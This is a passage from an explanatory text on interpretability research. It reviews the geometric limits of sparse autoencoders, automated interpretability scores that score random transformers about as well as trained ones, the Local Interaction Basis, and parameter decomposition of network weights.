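*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that each type of SAE can find only concepts of a certain shape. A ReLU feature fires when a·h + b is positive, which happens on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. A TopK SAE can separate concepts by angle, but it uses the same number of features for every input, however many dimensions a concept occupies.

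In two tests, clusters of points stood in for concepts. The first test was in two dimensions, and ReLU SAEs perfectly isolated a cluster far from the origin. For a cluster closer in, which no straight line could separate from the rest, their F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms) never rose above 0.5. In the second test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

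Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, whose features respond to the distance between h and a learned point. It isolated both two-dimensional clusters perfectly and had the cleanest features for the image classes of DINOv2, a vision model. They don't claim it is the best SAE for every purpose, and the concepts in their tests never overlapped. Because SpaDE relies on distances, stretching an axis can change its features too.

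### Interpretable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe a sample of features from each SAE, then scored how well the descriptions predicted where the features fired. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. When they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, the scores fell to near chance.

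A random network can preserve sparse structure in its input. If the input is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which combines new directions with the same sparse coefficients. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation but leave the question open.

They don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Features of the random networks mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those of the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The seed test of Gerasimov and colleagues also distinguishes trained from random networks. When they trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared. The interpretability score therefore fails here, but a researcher can add better checks. Shi and colleagues cite a related warning from Korznikov and co-workers (2026),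 whose SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

### Taking directions from the computation

An SAE is trained only on the activations, so its loss does not depend on which directions later layers use. This causes the error in the attention-value example. When the second axis becomes ten times longer, the output matrix becomes ten times less sensitive to it, so the feature's effect on the output stays the same. A method that multiplied size by sensitivity would give the same answer in all three networks.

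The Local Interaction Basis, which Bushnaq and co-workers at Apollo Research introduced in 2024, builds on this idea. It drops directions that don't matter for the computation and aligns the rest with the singular vectors of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that shows how the next layer responds to small changes in this one. It then scales each direction by its importance to later layers. Whitening the activations first leaves only a rotation undetermined, and the singular vectors fix that rotation as long as no two singular values are equal.

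In networks trained on modular addition and on CIFAR-10 images, the method found directions that mattered more to the computation than principal components did and interacted with fewer directions in the next layer. In language models it brought no substantial improvement, and the team concluded that it wasn't applicable to them in its current form. Superposition is one likely obstacle, because the method produces a basis, and a basis has too few directions to represent each feature separately.

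Parameter decomposition avoids that limit because, as Shi and colleagues describe it, it splits the trained weights into components instead of the activations. The components must add up to the original weights, and each input should need only a few of them. In the toy model with five features in two dimensions, the matrix W splits into five parts:

W = w₁e₁ᵀ + w₂e₂ᵀ + … + w₅e₅ᵀ,

where eᵢ is the i-th input axis. If only feature 1 is active, deleting the other four parts doesn't change Wx. Squashing the pentagon with an invertible matrix M turns each part into Mwᵢeᵢᵀ. The parts still add up to the new weights, each still has rank 1, and the same four are still unnecessary. None of these conditions depends on lengths or angles in the hidden layer.

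The training objective can make these methods depend on lengths again. Braun and co-workers (2025), who introduced one such method, encouraged simple components by penalising a norm of their singular values, and stretching a layer changes those values. A later version by Bushnaq and co-workers builds every component from rank-1 matrices, so it doesn't need that penalty.

Researchers first tested these methods on toy networks for which they thought they knew the right answer. Even for toy networks, the right answer was hard to establish. One of the first test cases was the 50-neuron network that had seemed to compute 100 functions, and whether it does is disputed.
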